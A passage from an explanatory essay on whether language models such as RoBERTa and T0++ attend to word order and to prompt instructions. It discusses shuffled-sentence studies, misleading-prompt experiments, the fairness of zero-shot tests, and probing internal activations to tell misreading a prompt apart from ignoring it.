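The evidence about people is weaker. Two experts on the task labelled 200 shuffled pairs and got 58.1% and 37.8% right, where guessing would give about 33%. But Sinha and colleagues had chosen only shuffles that RoBERTa answered correctly, so the model's score on them is 100% by design. In normal order, RoBERTa had got half of the pairs right and half wrong. Its averages imply that it would score about 54% on random shuffles of such a mixture, which is between the two experts' scores. The experts' shuffles may have been easier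 than random ones, so the comparison isn't exact, but it gives little reason to say that people fail catastrophically where models succeed.

Sinha and colleagues also reduced this insensitivity by rewarding RoBERTa for being uncertain about shuffled pairs while it learned the task as usual. The share of pairs with at least one correctly answered shuffle fell from 98.4% to 32.8%, and accuracy on normal sentences didn't fall. The original training had not rewarded the model for treating shuffled sentences differently. A model that answers a misleading prompt as if it were an entailment question might likewise be able to tell the two apart.

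The later study went further and trained language models on shuffled text from the start. They did only slightly worse than ordinary ones on the GLUE benchmark, which seemed to show that word order hardly matters to models. Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022), in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, answered that many GLUE tasks can be solved without it. On tasks that depend more on who did what to whom, the models trained on shuffled text lost more:

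| Test | Ordinary training text | Shuffled training text |
|---|---|---|
| COPA (causes and effects) | 61.6% | 59.7% |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 77.6% | 72.4% |
| WinoGrande (pronouns) | 62.9% | 55.7% |
| Winograd Schema Challenge (pronouns) | 73.5% | 62.9% |

*Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey, notes that many sentences can be understood without word order, but a minority can't. A high score on shuffled text may therefore show only that the test didn't require word order.

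The same reasoning applies to prompts. An entailment item with a question mark at the end contains most of what a reader needs to answer it, so a good score without a usable instruction is little evidence of how the reader treats instructions. The pronoun tasks correspond to tests where the right response depends on the instruction, such as those that ask for the opposite sentiment.

Misleading prompts favour Webson and Pavlick in one respect that shuffled sentences don't, because a question like "Is this French?" has a right answer, while a shuffled sentence may have no definite meaning and so no clearly right answer. People score low on entailment with this prompt because they answer the question correctly, not because they can't judge entailment. A model that gives the entailment answer has failed to answer the question it was asked, whatever the reason.

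### Whether zero-shot tests are fair to models

In a study of nested grammatical structures, Lampinen objects that a model may not treat a bare question as something to answer. As Webson and colleagues describe the objection, the model might instead leave a blank line for someone to fill in, joke about the question or ramble. These are all plausible continuations, so a poor score doesn't necessarily mean the model lacks the ability being tested.

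Webson and colleagues partly address this by using only instruction-tuned models, which have learned to answer questions directly. They also admit that their human experiment, which gave each person one test item and no practice, is a contrived way to study how people follow instructions. They prefer few-shot tests for measuring ability but still count the zero-shot evidence, because studies of several tasks and kinds of model have all found little sensitivity to instructions.

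Lampinen's objection applies to low scores. If a model doesn't treat the prompt as a question to answer, nothing makes it favour the correct word, so its score should be near chance with every prompt. This explains GPT-3's zero-shot results on RTE well, but not T0++'s 78% with the question about grammar, since T0++ evidently answered a question accurately, though not the one in the prompt. The objection therefore gives much less reason to distrust a missing gap between two scores when both are high than when both are low.

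### Evidence from inside a model

A model's answers alone don't show whether it misread a prompt or read it correctly and did something else. The difference might be visible in the model's internal activity, the lists of numbers it computes for each word. If those numbers encode that the user asked about grammar, even when the model goes on to judge entailment, misreading becomes a less likely explanation.

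Ravishankar and colleagues used this approach for word order. They left the language models unchanged and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on the models' numbers for pairs of words to predict which word came first in a normal sentence. With 2,000 training examples, the probe was right 81.5% of the time for an ordinary model, 66.0% for a model trained on shuffled text, and 50.4% for a model that had no access to word positions. Training on shuffled text had therefore not removed all information about word order.

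They traced some of that information to a flaw in the shuffling. Models split rare words into pieces, and the earlier researchers had shuffled the words before splitting them, so the pieces of each word stayed in their natural order. The models that seemed to learn without word order had therefore learned partly from the order of these pieces.

An experimenter could use a similar probe to look for the named task, but would need stricter controls. The word "grammatically" is part of the prompt, so a probe could succeed just by detecting that word. To rule this out, the experimenter could train the probe on some wordings of each task and test it on others that share no important words with them. When Ravishankar and colleagues predicted word positions, they took a similar precaution by testing the probe on words that were not in its training data.

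Even a successful probe would show only that the information is present, not that the model uses it. Webson and Pavlick note that the debate about word order depends on the same distinction between what models know and what they use. To show that a model uses the information, an experimenter would have to alter the part of its activity that represents the task and see whether the answer changes. This could be done with two models given a prompt about grammar, one that obeys the prompt and one that judges entailment instead. If replacing "grammar" with "entailment" in that part of the activity changed the first model's answers but not the second's, the second model would have registered the instruction without acting on it.
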